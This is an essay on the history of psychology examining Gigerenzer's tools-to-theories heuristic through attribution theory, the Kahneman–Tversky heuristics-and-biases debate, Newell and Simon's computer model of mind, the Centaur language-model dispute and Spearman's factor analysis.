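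Kelley's central idea also had an older source. In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill described a "method of difference", in which an investigator compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't, and looks for the condition that only the first case has. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, traces Kelley's definition of a cause to Mill through the psychologist Fritz Heider, who in 1958 compared the ordinary person to a scientist.

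Hilton also describes a problem that Jaspars, Hewstone and Fincham had pointed out with taking the ANOVA comparison literally. Three conditions with two levels each make eight combinations, and a full analysis needs data on all of them. McArthur's students had data on only four: the event itself, other people's reactions to the comedian, John's reactions to other comedians, and his reactions on other occasions. They didn't learn, for instance, how other people react to other comedians. Their information was enough to apply Mill's method but not to perform a full ANOVA.

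Jaspars and his colleagues worked out what Mill's method predicts for every pattern of information. If only John laughs, and he laughs at this comedian every time but at no others, the cause should be the combination of John and the comedian. McArthur had offered "some combination" as a single option and asked students to write down which one they meant, and 35% of the explanations named a combination. In two later studies that listed every combination as a possible answer, the figures were 61% and 48%, and the answers fitted Mill's method well.

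Kelley later recalled that he had added the ANOVA comparison, and the drawings of a cube that illustrated it, after he had written the paper. He thought of them as an aid to thinking and was not entirely happy that they gave the theory its label. His account is evidence against the claim that ANOVA suggested the theory to him, but it isn't decisive, since a psychologist who had spent years designing experiments with several conditions might think in those terms before drawing the cube. Mill's method is also a method for scientists, and it fits Gigerenzer's definition of a tool, which includes rules for evaluating hypotheses. Kelley therefore modelled the ordinary person on a scientist's way of testing ideas, but much of what he borrowed was more than a century old.

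The evidence is better for the second half of Gigerenzer's heuristic, that people who use a tool more readily accept a theory based on it. Heider had repeatedly suggested factor analysis as a model of causal reasoning. Like Brunswik's correlations, that method came from the rival camp, and American experimenters ignored the suggestion. They took up the idea when Kelley presented it with their own method, ANOVA. But Kelley's version was also far easier to test with a questionnaire, so familiarity with ANOVA may not have been the only reason they accepted it.

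The psychologist Bertram Malle has objected that the theory leaves out the way people usually explain intentional acts. If someone asks why Mary bought a ticket, a natural answer is that she wanted to see the comedian and thought the show would sell out. We can find these reasons without counting how often Mary or anyone else buys tickets. Malle accepts that people look for ordinary causes when behaviour is unintentional, as laughter often is. He also argues that Heider treated intentional action as a separate case and that later attribution researchers overlooked this. If he is right, the theory became narrower between Heider and Kelley. Gigerenzer would expect this if ANOVA had shaped the theory, because ANOVA treats persons and situations as sources of variation but doesn't represent what a person was trying to do.

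### Habits of use

Gigerenzer's second claim is that a theory modelled on a tool takes on the habits of the tool's users as well as its mathematics. Nineteenth-century astronomers trusted their theory and used significance tests to decide whether to discard an odd measurement. Psychologists generally trust their data and use similar tests to reject hypotheses. Gigerenzer suggests that if Kelley had trained as an astronomer, he would have described ordinary people as reasoning the way astronomers did. They would have started with a firm expectation about John and tested whether to believe the report that he laughed.

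Gigerenzer thinks that psychologists picked up three other habits from the way they learned statistics. Their textbooks presented the mixed routine of the 1950s as the only logic of inference, and left out the dispute about what a probability is. Frequentists define it as how often something happens in a long series of cases, so that the probability of a single event has no meaning, while subjectivists define it as a degree of belief, which anyone can have about a single event. Finally, researchers often didn't check the assumptions behind their tests.

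Gigerenzer sees all three habits in the research of Kahneman and Tversky. They built on the work of Ward Edwards, who in the 1960s compared people's judgements with Bayes's rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. Edwards found people reasonably good but too cautious, whereas Kahneman and Tversky emphasised errors. They gave people a problem, took the correct answer from probability theory or statistics, and explained deviations from that answer by heuristics, or mental short cuts. One of these is representativeness, judging how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case.

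### The cab problem

In one of their best-known problems, a cab hits someone at night and drives away. 85% of the city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. When the court tested the witness on equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs under similar conditions, he named the right colour 80% of the time. What is the probability that the cab was Blue?

Tversky and Kahneman applied Bayes's rule. They used the share of Blue cabs in the city, called the base rate, as the probability before the witness spoke:

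P(Blue | witness says Blue) = (.15 × .80) / (.15 × .80 + .85 × .20) = .12 / .29 ≈ .41.

The median answer was .80, and they concluded that people neglect base rates.

But the base rate describes all the cabs in the city, and the problem doesn't say how often each company's cabs are involved in accidents at night. Someone who thinks the 15% irrelevant for this reason might start by treating the two colours as equally likely. The rule then gives

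(.50 × .80) / (.50 × .80 + .50 × .20) = .80,

which is the typical answer. The philosopher Isaac Levi went further and argued that relying on the city's base rate would be the real fallacy.

A third approach treats the witness as an observer in a signal detection experiment. His 80% of correct answers came from a test with equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs. On the street, where Blue cabs are rarer, he might require stronger evidence before he says "Blue". In the standard model with two equal normal curves, a witness trying to minimise mistakes would say "Blue" only when the evidence is at least about 5.7 times (.85/.15) as likely to come from a Blue cab as from a Green one. He would then recognise about 43% of Blue cabs and mistake 3% of Green ones for Blue, and the probability that the cab was Blue would be about .71. Other assumptions about how he shifts his cut-off give other results.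 According to Gigerenzer, such Neyman-Pearson solutions range from .28 to .82, about the range of people's actual answers.

This is a strong argument against grading people by their distance from .41, but it doesn't show that those who answered .80 had reasoned well. They may simply have repeated the witness's accuracy, which was also .80.

### Three biases and how to reduce them

Gigerenzer (1991) argued in a separate chapter that most so-called cognitive illusions do not violate probability theory. He supported this with experiments that changed the question or the procedure.

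Overconfidence was one of the targets. In the usual experiment, people answer questions such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and say how sure they are of each answer. When they say they are 100% sure, they are right about 80% of the time, and when they say 90%, about 75%. A frequentist would object that this compares a belief about one answer with a frequency over many. Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting therefore gave people several hundred questions, asked for their confidence after each, and also asked at intervals how many of the last 50 (or 10, 5 or 2) they had got right. In these frequency estimates, 80% to 90% of the participants no longer overestimated themselves, but they were overconfident again when they went back to single questions.

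The second target was the Linda problem. Participants read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and bright, that she studied philosophy, and that as a student she cared deeply about discrimination. They then judged whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most chose the second. Since every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, this breaks the conjunction rule that two things cannot be more probable together than either is alone. Klaus Fiedler instead asked how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. The share who broke the rule fell from 77% to 27%.

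In the engineer-lawyer problem, Kahneman and Tversky told one group of students that psychologists had described 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group the numbers were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. The students read five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random, and estimated for each the probability that the person was an engineer. By Bayes's rule, the odds in the second group should be more than five times the odds in the first, since (70/30) ÷ (30/70) is about 5.4. The two groups' average estimates were nearly the same. But Kahneman and Tversky had made up the descriptions, and base rates matter only if the selection is random. When Gigerenzer, Wolfgang Hell and Hartmut Blank let participants draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, their estimates came closer to Bayes's rule than to complete neglect of the base rates.

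### Kahneman and Tversky's reply

Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, replied that Gigerenzer was attacking views they had never held. They wrote that only two of the twelve biases in their 1974 article concerned probabilities of single events, so a philosophical objection to such probabilities could not invalidate the rest. Several of the others involved frequencies or quantities that an experimenter could check.

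They called Gigerenzer's position "normative agnosticism" because it seemed to leave no way to judge any belief about a single event mistaken. They asked whether someone who gives a probability of .99 to both an event and its opposite has made no error. They added that the conjunction rule needs no numbers and follows from logic: whenever "A and B" is true, A is true. Their participants had also broken the rule when choosing bets, including bets on dice for real money, where breaking it reduced their chance of winning.

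Kahneman and Tversky replied that the urn experiment had weakened base-rate neglect without removing it. Participants judged six informative descriptions, and their average estimate for each one missed the Bayesian answer by 6.6 to 15.5 percentage points in the direction that representativeness predicts. Other experimenters had let people draw numbered balls from a bingo cage and also found that participants gave base rates too little weight. But Kahneman and Tversky now said the evidence showed that people generally underweight stated base rates rather than ignore them, a weaker claim than "neglect" suggests.

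The results of the frequency version of the Linda problem did not surprise Kahneman and Tversky, who had tested a similar question in 1983. They had asked how many of 100 men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and how many were both over 55 and had had one. Only 25% of people broke the conjunction rule, compared with 65% when the question asked for percentages. Kahneman and Tversky thought that imagining 100 men makes it easy to see that one group is part of the other. This would help only people who answered both questions, so they predicted that the error would return if different people answered each one.

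They tested this on students at Stanford, who estimated how many of 1,000 women like Linda belonged to various groups. Of the students who judged both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, 64% obeyed the rule. But when separate groups of students judged the two categories, the median estimate was in the range 13 to 20 for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers. Gigerenzer attributed the error to judgements about single events, but that cannot explain this result, because both groups were estimating frequencies.

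Kahneman and Tversky also rejected the frequentist defence of overconfidence. Experimenters usually tell participants to make their stated confidence match how often they expect to be right, so comparing confidence with accuracy follows from the instructions. The comparison also matters outside the laboratory, since a patient whose surgeon is 99% sure of success would want to know if the surgeon is right only 75% of the time when she says this. Ruth May had already found a gap between people's confidence in single answers and their estimates of how many they got right. Her students answered 72% of questions correctly. Their average confidence was 81%, but they estimated that they had got only 63% right. Asking about frequency removed the overconfidence but produced an equally large underestimate.

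### Gigerenzer's answer

Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, denied that he had claimed all frequency judgements were accurate. He and his colleagues had proposed models that predict when they will be. One model explains why some frequency versions of a problem make Bayes's rule easier to apply. If the cab problem is stated for 100 cabs, the witness will call 12 of the 15 Blue cabs "Blue", and also 17 of the 85 Green ones, so 12 of the 29 cabs he calls "Blue" are Blue. This takes fewer steps than the calculation with percentages. In problems presented this way, about half of the answers followed Bayes's rule, roughly three times as many as with probabilities.

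Gigerenzer's main complaint was that Kahneman and Tversky applied the conjunction rule without considering what their words meant to participants. In everyday English, "probable" can mean "plausible", and a listener who hears "Linda is a bank teller" beside the longer sentence may take it to mean that she is not a feminist. He also did not accept the experiment with separate groups as evidence of a fallacy, because no individual had contradicted himself. Kahneman and Tversky had anticipated this objection by comparing the experiment to a drug trial, which can show that one drug works better than another although no patient takes both. The comparison works for studying what causes people's estimates, but less well for judging whether a particular person is irrational.

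Gigerenzer had a stronger case when he complained that the heuristics were vague. Researchers could attribute the neglect of base rates to representativeness, and excessive reliance on them to anchoring on the first number given. Without an account of when each heuristic operates, researchers can explain almost any result with one of them. In a postscript, Kahneman and Tversky replied that much good psychology has the same fault. They wrote that the Gestalt psychologists' principles of how people group shapes had stayed useful without specifying the grouping for every display.

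### The joint experiment

Ralph Hertwig, a colleague of Gigerenzer's, suspected that the separate groups had misunderstood "and". A phrase such as "friends and colleagues" usually includes people who are just one or the other, and "bank tellers and active feminists" might too. In an experiment in Munich, he asked how many of 1,000 women like Linda belonged to each group. The average estimate was 132 for bank tellers, 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". When he used "and", 30% of the participants asked him what he meant.

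Kahneman and Hertwig then agreed to settle the matter together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) report three experiments in which separate groups of students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. The main test was the phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which both sides accepted as clear. Hertwig predicted that this wording would eliminate the conjunction effect, and Kahneman predicted that the effect would remain.

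| Average estimate out of 100 | Experiment 1: one other group to judge | Experiment 2: no other group | Experiment 3: five other groups, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Joined by "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not asked |

Kahneman was right in the first experiment, in which students also estimated the number of high school teachers. Hertwig proposed dropping this extra question, and in the second experiment the effect disappeared with the wordings "and are" and "who are" but remained with "and". Kahneman proposed the third experiment, in which students first ranked several groups, and the effect came back. Neither man had expected the extra questions to matter so much. A second character, James, whose description suggested an artist rather than a Republican, produced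 no effect in the first experiment but a clear one in the third.

Hertwig and Kahneman each kept part of their view. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one cause of the effect, but pointed out that the extra groups had lowered the estimates for bank tellers and left those for feminist bank tellers about the same. An experimenter could therefore make the effect appear or disappear by choosing what else to ask. Kahneman thought that the extra groups led people to compare types of person, while a single question made them attend to the exact wording. He granted that he had arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, and suggested ways to test it.

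### Later findings on frequency formats

Later results have mostly gone against Hertwig's original explanation. Katya Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson asked participants how they understood "and" in problems like Linda's. Most took it to mean both things at once, and people who did so still made conjunction errors, whether the question concerned probabilities or frequencies. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the joint study two decades later in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They found the effect again for Linda but not for James, and found no support for ambiguity as the cause. FORRT's catalogue of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*

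Questions about frequencies may help because they usually mention a definite group, such as 100 women like Linda, rather than because they use frequencies. Questions about probability usually don't mention one. When researchers varied the format and the mention of a group separately, people made fewer conjunction errors with either format if the question mentioned a group. This fits Kahneman and Tversky's idea that people need to see one set inside another, and it counts against the idea that the mind handles frequencies but not probabilities.

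Gigerenzer's side has fared better on other points. In *The rationality wars*, Gigerenzer (2024) recalls that he, Peter Sedlmeier and Hertwig tried to repeat Tversky and Kahneman's famous 1973 experiment, which asked people how often certain letters occur in different positions in words, and found no systematic bias. He also stresses how much the experiments had changed. In 1966 Tversky and Edwards gave each of 24 participants 1,000 trials with a random device, in sessions of about an hour. Kahneman and Tversky later relied on written problems that took a few minutes and gave participants no chance to learn. People often judge probabilities differently when they learn them from experience than when they read about them.

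### Where the single correct answer came from

Gigerenzer's claim about habits requires both that Kahneman and Tversky's standards were flawed and that their belief in one correct answer came from the way psychologists used statistics. He supports the second point mainly with a resemblance between the textbooks and much of the research on judgement, which both presented one logic of inference and one meaning of probability.

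The resemblance is close in the cab problem, where Tversky and Kahneman defended .41 against several reasonable alternatives, but weaker in the Linda problem. The conjunction rule holds in every standard theory of probability that applies to single events, so Kahneman and Tversky did not need to overlook a rival school of statistics to use it. Their dispute with Gigerenzer over Linda was mostly about whether the rule should apply to a single woman at all and what participants took the words to mean.

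Others had raised the same objections without any theory about tools. Frequentists and subjectivists were already arguing over single events in the 1920s, and the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen challenged Kahneman and Tversky's standards in 1981. In a later history, Gigerenzer himself gives these standards a different origin, as part of an ideal of rationality that economists and strategists developed after the Second World War, which included Bayes's rule and the maximisation of expected utility. He also calls the dispute "firmly normative", meaning it is about what counts as good reasoning. Psychologists could have had this argument even if their journals had never required a significance test.

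Researchers with much the same statistical training had also reached the opposite verdict. In 1967 the psychologists Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach reviewed 110 articles and judged that statistics gave a good first approximation to how people make inferences. The move from experiments with urns to written problems probably did more to change that verdict than any habit of data analysis. It is an example of tools affecting the kind of data that scientists collect.

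Kahneman and Tversky expected ordinary people to use statistics that psychologists did not normally use themselves. Gigerenzer calls this a double standard, because researchers said that people should reason from data to hypotheses with Bayes's rule but used significance tests to draw their own conclusions. The mismatch is also evidence against his explanation, because a norm copied from psychologists' routine practice would have required people to perform significance tests. His claim can be defended only in the looser form that psychologists learned from their textbooks to expect a single answer, and then looked for that answer in a different branch of statistics.

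## The computer as a model of the mind, and Herbert Simon's reply

Gigerenzer's other main example of a tool that became a theory is the computer. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist in Pittsburgh, and his colleague Allen Newell began to describe human thinking as a computer program. In *Mind as Computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) traced this theory to the computer itself. Statistics can't explain its origin, because Simon considered the usual significance tests inappropriate for his research. Simon commented on Gigerenzer and Goldstein's manuscript in letters and emails, much of which they later printed in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*.

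### Calculation as factory work

In 1791 the French engineer Gaspard de Prony started work on mathematical tables for the new decimal system, including some 200,000 logarithms to at least 14 decimal places. Daston recounts in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950* that Prony had read Adam Smith's description of a pin factory and decided to manufacture logarithms the same way. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas, and seven or eight people trained in algebra broke them down into simple steps. Seventy or eighty human calculators who knew only elementary arithmetic then did millions of additions and subtractions.

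The method of differences made this possible. The gaps between the squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 3, 5, 7 and 9, so they grow by 2 each time. To find the next square without multiplying, a worker adds 2 to the last gap, which gives 11, and adds 11 to 25, which gives 36. Logarithms don't follow such a simple pattern, but a formula that does can come close enough over a short stretch of the table.

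The English mathematician Charles Babbage saw that a machine could replace the workers at the bottom, whose calculations he said "may almost be termed mechanical". He designed a Difference Engine to do their additions, and later a more general Analytical Engine, which he never completed. Gigerenzer (2015) notes in *Computers* that Babbage named the Analytical Engine's parts the "mill" and the "store", after the textile industry, and took its punched cards from the Jacquard loom.

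Organised calculation was older than Prony. From 1767 the British Astronomer Royal, Nevil Maskelyne, had paid people around the country to work at home, calculating tables for navigators by following instructions on printed forms. But Daston agrees that Prony's project combined calculation with modern manufacturing methods. Gigerenzer and Goldstein think it also lowered the standing of calculation. Enlightenment writers had treated skill at calculating as a mark of intelligence, but now unskilled workers could do calculations. This made a calculating machine easier to imagine, but also made it an unlikely model for the mind. Comparing the mind to a computer became attractive only when people realised that computers could handle symbols of any kind, not just numbers.

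### The Logic Theorist

Newell understood early that computers could manipulate symbols. His first computing job, at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, was to make a card-fed calculator print symbols for the aircraft on a radar screen. Simon learned to program IBM's first stored-program computer, the 701, in the summer of 1954. Later that summer he began to think of people and computers alike as systems that manipulate symbols.

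Their first program, the Logic Theorist, searched for proofs of theorems in symbolic logic. It worked by trial and error but used heuristics to narrow the search, such as choosing a step that reduced the difference between the current expression and the goal. Before the program could run on a machine, Newell wrote its subroutines, or self-contained blocks of instructions, on cards. Simon's wife, his children and several graduate students each took one card and followed its instructions, and together they proved theorems. Simon was delighted when Gigerenzer and Goldstein pointed out the similarity to Prony's workshop, which had never occurred to him.

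In 1958 Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that they had built the program to prove theorems and had not designed it directly as a theory of human behaviour, but later in the same article they said that it explained how people solve problems in logic. Gigerenzer and Sturm (2011), in *¿Herramientas=teorías=datos?*, call the evidence for this later claim mainly rhetorical, because much of it consisted of comparisons between the program and older psychological ideas such as insight. The 1958 article is still good evidence for the tools-to-theories heuristic, because it shows researchers turning a tool they had built for another purpose into a theory of human thinking.

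The timing fits less well, because the heuristic requires a tool in daily use and Simon had been programming for one summer at most. Familiarity with computers also wasn't enough to produce a theory of thought. John von Neumann, who helped design the modern computer, compared its vacuum tubes with nerve cells but did not propose such a theory. Alan Turing asked whether a machine could imitate a person, and thought that a person plainly could not imitate a machine. Anyone could expose a human pretending to be a computer by asking for the square root of 365,364,363.

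### Serial processing and isolated subroutines

Simon named one feature that he took from the computer. Conventional computers carry out instructions one after another, and in 1979 he wrote that "it was natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings". He and his colleagues therefore designed EPAM, a program that simulates how people memorise verbal material, to learn an amount roughly proportional to the time it spent.

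An assumption can come from a machine and still be true of people. In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), Simon defended serial processing with evidence about attention. He wrote that most people can chew gum while they walk, but very few can hold a technical conversation while driving through heavy traffic. He concluded that conscious thought works largely in series, even though networks of nerve cells work in parallel. This evidence offers less support for EPAM, which describes events that last milliseconds or tens of milliseconds. Simon admitted that it was not yet clear whether serial or parallel models were better at that level.

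Gigerenzer and Sturm's other example is Willem Levelt's 1989 model of speaking. In *The ability to speak*, Levelt (1995) describes speech as produced by specialised components that perform "specific subroutines", such as finding words, building grammatical structure and computing the sounds of an utterance. Gigerenzer and Sturm argue that he also adopted a rule of good programming style. Programming textbooks advise writing each subroutine so that it doesn't depend on the rest of the program and the main program doesn't depend on its inner workings. A computer runs just as well if programmers ignore this advice, but they follow it because isolated subroutines are easier for people to read, write and correct.

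In Levelt's model the components of speech are isolated from one another in this way, an assumption that Sotaro Kita and Stephen Levinson criticized. Isolation is better evidence of the computer's influence than seriality is, because programmers isolate components to keep a program readable, and no programmer has to read a speaker's brain. But Levelt also connected isolation with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea that some mental processes have no access to what the rest of the mind knows. He could have taken the principle from Fodor, although Fodor also thought of the mind in computational terms.

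Newell and Simon's theory also changed the kind of data used. Most experimental psychologists at the time compared groups of randomly assigned participants. Newell and Simon ran a program, printed its intermediate steps, and compared them with transcripts of individuals thinking aloud as they solved the same problem. The printouts were a new kind of evidence, but the German psychologist Karl Duncker had already asked people to think aloud, and Simon cited his work as a forerunner.

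### Why psychologists were slow to accept it

In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them. Gigerenzer and Goldstein argue that psychologists showed little interest because they lacked experience with computers.

Their best evidence comes from Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies. George Miller, who co-founded it, was so sympathetic to the new approach that Newell and Simon at first accused him of stealing their ideas. The Center also had its own computer, a PDP-4C. In 1965–66 the machine was used for an average of 83 hours a week, but 56 of those hours went on debugging and maintenance. In 1966 the Center issued a technical report called *Programmanship*, with a joking subtitle about outdoing a computer without tearing it apart. By 1969 the Center had used the computer to run experiments but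 had produced no simulations of thinking.

The idea spread slowly even in Simon's own department, at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. From about 1961 he, Newell and a colleague had government money for computer simulation, and they tried to recruit younger psychologists. Simon recalled that most of them "did not become believers" and stayed as close to behaviourism as they dared.

Computers then became more common. The share of cognitive research grants from the US National Institute of Mental Health that included computer costs rose from 15% in 1967 to 46% in 1975. Simon estimated that the number of active researchers in the new psychology doubled or tripled between about 1973 and 1979. Gigerenzer and Goldstein attribute this growth mainly to personal computers, which let psychologists work with a machine directly instead of through its staff. Simon found this explanation convincing.

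The change seems to have been more gradual. By 1973, every paper from Carnegie Mellon at its own symposium on cognition mentioned computer simulation. Apple began selling its first personal computers in 1976 and 1977, and IBM followed in 1981. Personal computers may have spread the computer model of the mind to the rest of the profession, but they cannot explain its earlier success at Carnegie Mellon.

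The Harvard figures also have a simpler explanation than the heuristic's. A psychologist whose computer was usually out of order could not write or test a simulation, however much she liked the theory. Miller accepted the idea that the mind is a program years before the computer was any use to him. The computer was therefore a practical requirement for research rather than a source of sympathy for the idea.

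Most of Gigerenzer's cases lack a comparison with people who did not use the tool, but philosophers provide one here. From 1960 Hilary Putnam argued that mental states are related to the brain much as software is related to hardware. Gigerenzer and Sturm report that his papers soon had great influence among philosophers, while psychologists remained reluctant or unaware. They use this to show that psychologists did not take up the analogy even when it was available. But philosophers accepted it sooner, although they did not depend on computers for their daily work. Gigerenzer and Sturm reply that an abstract argument could succeed in philosophy because it dealt only with the general relation of mind and body. If so, the heuristic describes how people accept a theory that they must use in the laboratory, but explains little about how they come to believe that the mind is a kind of computer.

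### Simon's letters

In a September 1994 email, Simon called the heuristic "a valuable antidote" to the doctrine that science begins with theories, which descend from heaven as inspiration. He also agreed that the computer was the crucial new factor behind the cognitive revolution. But he asked whether Gigerenzer and Goldstein had made their case too one-sided. His own work on discovery had emphasised data, and he did not want anyone to replace theory with another single starting point ("Down with first causes!").

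His main objection was that only people already wondering how to describe humans as information processors could see the computer as a model of thought. He and Newell had come from studies of how organisations make decisions and from a large experiment on an Air Force early warning station. Without that background, he thought, they would have missed this, as the engineers and mathematicians had. He granted that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of artificial intelligence, had independently arrived at the idea of modelling symbolic processes on computers. But they based their programs on formal logic and had "no glimpse of heuristic search".

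This kind of evidence counts against Gigerenzer, because a theory of the same subject guided people to the tool. Heuristic search also had sources outside the computer. Newell had studied with George Pólya, a mathematician who wrote about rules of thumb for solving problems, and Simon had worked on how people settle for a good enough choice when they cannot find the best one. Simon was recalling events from forty years earlier and liked to stress psychology's continuity with its past, but the different reactions of Turing, von Neumann and Minsky support him. All three knew the computer, and how each interpreted it depended on the questions he was already asking.

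In 1996 Simon also objected to the word "metaphor" in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's subtitle. He regarded a program that simulates thinking as a theory in the same sense as a set of equations in physics. His 1992 article explains why. A program determines the computer's next state from its present state and its input, so it has the form

next state = F(present state, input).

Physicists use a rule of this form to simulate the orbit of Mars. The state is the planet's position and velocity, and F comes from Newton's laws. In a simulation of someone solving a problem, the state is what the person has in mind, and F contains the rules for choosing the next step. Simon concluded that a program is a system of equations "literally, not metaphorically".

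Simon was right that a program can state a theory. A program can predict the orbit of Mars without Mars being a computer, but Simon believed something stronger about the mind. He and Newell held that minds and computers are both physical systems that process symbols, and that such systems have what general intelligence requires. He pointed out that a simulation of problem solving actually solves problems. Simulating an orbit, by contrast, doesn't move a planet. Because the program solves the problem, its steps are sufficient for the task, but Simon still needed his transcripts to show that people take the same steps.

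### A spiral instead of a starting point

Gigerenzer and Goldstein accepted Simon's objection to first causes. They now say that asking which came first is the wrong question, and that tools, data and theories influence one another in a process more like a spiral than a straight line. A theory inspired by a tool may require new data, and researchers may then use the same tool to test it. One of their examples is signal detection theory, which deals with both false alarms and misses. In Simon's case, the computer supplied the language of the theory and ran the simulations that tested it.

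Their concession does not affect the more detailed claims. Simon could have studied people as information processors without a computer, but he would have had less reason to assume that they work serially or to describe their thoughts as subroutines. As he said himself, the computer also made a loose idea precise enough to run. But if his memory is accurate, it did not give him the basic idea. Gigerenzer and Goldstein nevertheless end their chapter by repeating that new tools rather than new data inspired the theory. That is compatible with Simon's letters, since he traced the idea to an earlier theory rather than to data.

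The spiral is also harder to test than the original heuristic, because almost any history will fit the claim that tools, data and theories influence one another. The heuristic predicts that a theory drawn from an unfamiliar tool will not catch on, and historians can look for exceptions. The spiral becomes informative only when someone specifies which part of a theory came from which source, as Simon did for seriality and heuristic search.

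### Nickles and the crowbar

A theory could be true even if a tool suggested it. Nickles asks what we can learn about the world from a tool's success, and compares scientific methods to a crowbar. A crowbar has to fit the thing it moves at one end and a human hand at the other. If it works, both ends must fit fairly well, so we learn something about the world, such as that it isn't a liquid, in which a crowbar would be useless. But we would be wrong to infer that the world is shaped like the handle, a mistake Nickles calls the crowbar fallacy. The isolated subroutines in Levelt's model may be an example, since programmers isolate subroutines for their own convenience.

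Nickles's main example comes from physics. Some physicists, following John Wheeler's slogan "it from bit", have gone from making useful computer models of physical processes to saying that the universe is itself a quantum computer that transforms strings of information. Nickles accepts that the models can be revealing, but complains that their makers move too quickly from describing simulations to describing reality.

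He makes the same point about animals. Biologists can use decision theory to describe how animals store food or choose mates, as if each animal had calculated its best option. Evolution could have produced the same behaviour with much simpler mechanisms, such as a female sage grouse's response to the male's dance. A good description of what an animal achieves therefore doesn't show how the animal does it. Similarly, Simon's family showed that people can carry out a program when someone hands them the cards, but not that people do this whenever they think.

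Nickles also warns that if researchers turn a method into a theory and then test the theory with data from the same method, the two will support each other whether or not the theory is true. They may also ignore data from other methods. Simon had a partial defence, because his transcripts came from people and not from the computer. But a researcher who sorts a transcript into goals and steps is already describing it in the language of the program, so this evidence was not fully independent.

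The history of computer chess supports Nickles. In 1957 Simon also predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and he hoped to achieve this by programming the heuristics of human experts. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. One of its programmers, Joe Hoane, said that Deep Blue played "through sheer speed of calculation" and did not try to imitate human thought.

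### Centaur

Psychologists are now arguing about whether language models can serve as models of human thinking. In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues presented one such model, Centaur, in *Nature*. They built it by further training Meta's language model Llama on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people had made over ten million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than psychologists' existing models did in nearly every experiment.

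Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues replied in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They argued that good predictions do not show that Centaur reaches its answers as people do, and pointed out that it can recall far longer strings of digits than any human. Gigerenzer had drawn a similar contrast ten years earlier, writing that Simon saw the computer as a route to a theory of mind, while enthusiasts for big data thought it meant "the end of theory".

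Simon's definition of a theory doesn't settle the dispute, because a trained network also calculates its next state from its present state and its input. His 1992 article gives a more useful test, which is that a law begins to explain, as well as describe, when its numbers stand for real characteristics of the system, such as how fast a person's memory stores information. EPAM's designers could say what its parts represented. Centaur contains billions of numbers adjusted by training, and its successful predictions don't show what those numbers correspond to in a person.

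Binz's group also used Centaur in a way that avoids this problem. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and a simpler model got wrong, and used these cases to revise the simpler model until it predicted about as well as Centaur. The revised model has rules that a psychologist can read and test.

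## Factor analysis and the general factor of intelligence

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common, such as defining words and completing visual patterns. Psychologists call this the positive manifold. Across more than 460 datasets, the average correlation between tests was about .30, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this pattern to a single general ability, now written *g*, and devised an early form of factor analysis to measure it. Tanner and Simon each had a tool before they had a theory, but Spearman made his own tool, so his theory seems to have come first. Later psychologists, however, used the finished method and based new theories of intelligence and personality on its results.

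### One factor and four tests

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measures by a few latent variables, quantities that nobody observes directly. The simplest model has one latent variable, *g*, which affects every test:

score on test i = λᵢ · g + eᵢ

Scores and *g* are on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The number λᵢ is the test's loading, or how strongly it depends on *g*. Everything peculiar to the test, including luck, goes into eᵢ. Two tests have nothing in common except *g*, so their correlation is the product of their loadings:

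rᵢⱼ = λᵢ × λⱼ

Suppose four tests all correlate .36 with one another. Loadings of .6 on *g* fit these correlations perfectly, because .6 × .6 = .36. On this account, *g* is responsible for 36% of the variation in each test, and the other 64% is specific to the test.

The model can fail to fit the data, since four tests have six correlations and only four loadings to explain them. Spearman could also check one of its predictions by hand. If tests 1 and 2 are each correlated with a third test k, the ratio of the two correlations is (λ₁λₖ)/(λ₂λₖ) = λ₁/λ₂. Because λₖ cancels, the ratio should be the same whichever third test is used.

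### Spearman's general intelligence

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, wanted to know whether clever children are also better at telling apart tones, shades and weights. He credited the idea to Francis Galton, who reported in 1883 that men of marked ability were unusually good at noticing small differences in weight. Ten years later, J. Gilbert compared about 1,200 schoolchildren's test results with their teachers' estimates of "general ability". Researchers were therefore using the notion that people differ in a general mental ability before Spearman had a method for measuring it.

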